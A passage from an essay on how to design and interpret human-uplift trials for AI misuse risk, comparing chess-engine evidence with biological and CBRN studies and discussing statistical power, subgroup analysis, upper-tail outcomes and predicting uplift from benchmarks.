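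The evidence that motivated people use AI more is therefore much better than the evidence that AI adds more to their abilities. The first finding still matters for misuse. Most Lichess players never open the free analysis, but someone planning an attack has already decided to make an effort, so low use among ordinary people is no reason to expect low use among attackers.

### Are games a best case or an underestimate?

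Games look like a best case for learning from AI. The program is almost always right, it costs little or nothing, and professionals have had years and strong financial reasons to study with it. Even so, the measured gains in unaided play were mostly modest or concentrated in the opening. A laboratory novice whose AI is sometimes wrong and whose feedback is slow should learn less.

But engines don't explain their moves and can't do anything outside the game. A language model can answer a beginner's questions, look at a photograph and suggest what to check next. AI can also direct some physical lab work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot, running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, assembled DNA with the expected sequences. In another system, BioMARS, a robot directed by AI grew cells about as well as people do. According to an analysis that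 Chan and colleagues cite, other researchers exaggerate how much the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. If that is right, AI could help a novice more than the evidence from games suggests.

Chan and colleagues still conclude that hands-on skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly concludes that AI provides a large uplift in biological information but a low and uncertain one across the whole process. A robot that works in a well-equipped laboratory also doesn't help a novice without access to such a laboratory.

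Both readings can be right because one concerns the skill people retain and the other concerns their performance with AI assistance. Games are close to a best case for retained skill, except that game programs don't explain their moves, and that might matter a lot. Tournament records underestimate assisted performance almost by definition, because players aren't allowed to use the program. Letting a chess program choose every move shows how large the effect becomes when AI can do the entire task. So the main uncertainty is how much of a dangerous project people will be able to delegate, and we can't learn that from chess.

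### Testing people with the AI and without it

Most uplift trials test participants only while they have the AI. A second test without it would show how much they had learned, which matters for safeguards. If users retain little, closing a suspicious account removes most of the help, but if they retain a lot, the developer has to stop them earlier.

One objection to testing unaided skill is that a determined person can switch to an open-weight model, so such skill matters less than it does in a chess tournament. The test also takes laboratory time. Researchers could take the AI away from a random half of its users midway through a trial, but each comparison would then include fewer people.

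*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes also testing the AI alone. This would show whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers, the same question that freestyle chess raised. Testing the AI alone is easy for computer tasks, but for laboratory work it requires a robot.

Chan and colleagues would also separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. The pilot trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) supports a design that traces failures to a specific part of the procedure. This would show which parts of the task AI helps with, though more measurements also produce more chance findings.

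In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 participants wrote plans for invented attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Experts graded the plans, and nobody carried them out. The study reports the effects of using a language model separately for creating a plan and revising one, and in at least one of the four areas these effects went in opposite directions. But nobody revised a plan without the model. People who improved their plans on the second day had also had four more hours to work on them, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

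### Allowing time to practise

An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI might show little uplift but could succeed after six months of learning about it. The four hours of AI training in the laboratory trial may be enough to learn the interface but not to learn to recognize wrong answers.

Researchers could randomly assign participants different amounts of practice on harmless tasks beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly recommend varying people's familiarity with the model and letting them use it repeatedly. A short study can give misleading results, as the chess experiment with the help button did early on.

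A trial with six months of practice would test a model that is already half a year old. Developers may also change the model along the way. While still designing a study, one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. Developers could guarantee access to a fixed version, but researchers would then depend on the developers' cooperation.

### Who should take part?

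Chan and colleagues want studies to report results separately by type of user and level of expertise. They expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can combine that help with skills and equipment they already have. States may gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement in a state's abilities could matter more. People with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

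Gupta and colleagues instead exclude people at both ends of the skill range. They argue that people with no training couldn't act on the advice, and that including skilled people, who could already plan an attack, would confuse existing ability with uplift.

The argument for excluding skilled people from a trial is weak if the trial has a control group, because the control group shows what equally skilled people can do without AI. Excluding them is reasonable if the only question is whether AI creates new attackers. But a trial that excludes them can't test whether AI makes capable scientists more dangerous, the concern behind Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons.

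The stronger objection to reporting by skill is statistical. If $N$ people split equally between two conditions, and individual results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimated effect of AI has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$. If researchers estimate it separately for a skilled half and an unskilled half, each estimate has twice that variance, and the difference between them has

$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{N} = \frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

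Detecting a difference between two halves of a study's participants takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect if the difference is as large as that effect, and sixteen times as many if it is half as large. Paskov and colleagues report a median of 110 participants in the studies they discussed, so most subgroup results will be descriptive at best.

Motivation is harder to record than skill. Researchers could measure it before assigning people to groups, for instance by timing how long they persist at an unpaid puzzle. They could also randomly offer some people large bonuses, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that bonuses may tempt people in the control group to use AI secretly. Search engines increasingly include AI, which also makes it harder to keep the control group from using it. A person who works hard for a bonus may behave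 quite differently from one who wants to cause harm.

### Looking at the best results

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that misuse research should focus on the worst-case uplift for determined people rather than the average gain for typical users. Trials could report how many participants pass each of several thresholds and how the top tenth of each group performed.

The study by Gupta and colleagues shows what averages can miss. It counts an uplift as material only if the average score rises by at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones, with statistically significant differences. Suppose AI raised 5% of participants from a zero chance of success to 80% and did nothing for anyone else. The average would rise by

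$$0.05 \times 80 = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

which is well below the bar. By its own criteria, the study found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The developers then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds. The study did set these criteria in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient definition after seeing the results.

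A small trial can miss the upper tail because few people are in it. If 1% of participants can succeed with AI, a group of 77 has a 46% chance of containing none of them, since $0.99^{77} \approx 0.46$. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 300 people. Researchers could avoid recruiting hundreds of beginners by choosing people who are probably just short of the threshold, where the table above suggests that AI's effect matters most. That would make the trial more informative about dangerous users but less informative about the public.

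Proposals also conflict over how much evidence to require. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to worry about, because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends cutting the accepted risk of a false alarm from the usual 5% to 0.5% for new claims. Meeting both standards requires much larger trials. In the earlier calculation for the laboratory trial, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate required about 250 people per group. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 440, and also cutting the false-alarm risk to 0.5% requires about 720.

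The size of the effect matters even more. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. Detecting an increase that large with a 5% false-alarm risk takes only about 45 people per group, fewer than the laboratory trial had. But a fivefold minimum seems too lenient for the most dangerous tasks, because a doubling could matter a great deal if many people attempt them. The stricter false-alarm standard also seems the wrong priority for safety decisions, because a developer can relax an unnecessary safeguard later.

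### Keeping up with new models

A chess researcher can rerun an old game through a new engine overnight, but researchers running an uplift trial have to recruit new participants, and developers have usually released better models by the time they report their results.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

$$U = \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

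Here $U$ is performance with AI divided by performance without it, each $B$ is a new model's score on a benchmark, and the weights $\beta$ come from past trials. Developers would run a full trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a fixed level.

This would save a lot of time, but there is little data to fit it with. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, only one of which released its data, and the tasks and participants varied widely. Benchmarks may also be poor predictors. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, uplift in biological information is already close to its ceiling, while uplift across the whole process doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic's trials with experts are the closest thing to a standard test, but they follow no common standard, and outsiders can't repeat them.

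A more reliable method would be to include an older model in each new trial. Some participants would use the new model, some the old one, and some neither. If the old model's users did better than its users in the previous trial, the participants or the conditions must have changed, and researchers could allow for that when judging the new model. Chess researchers do something similar when they grade games from different decades with the same engine. The extra group would make each trial about 50% larger, and the developer would have to keep the old model available.
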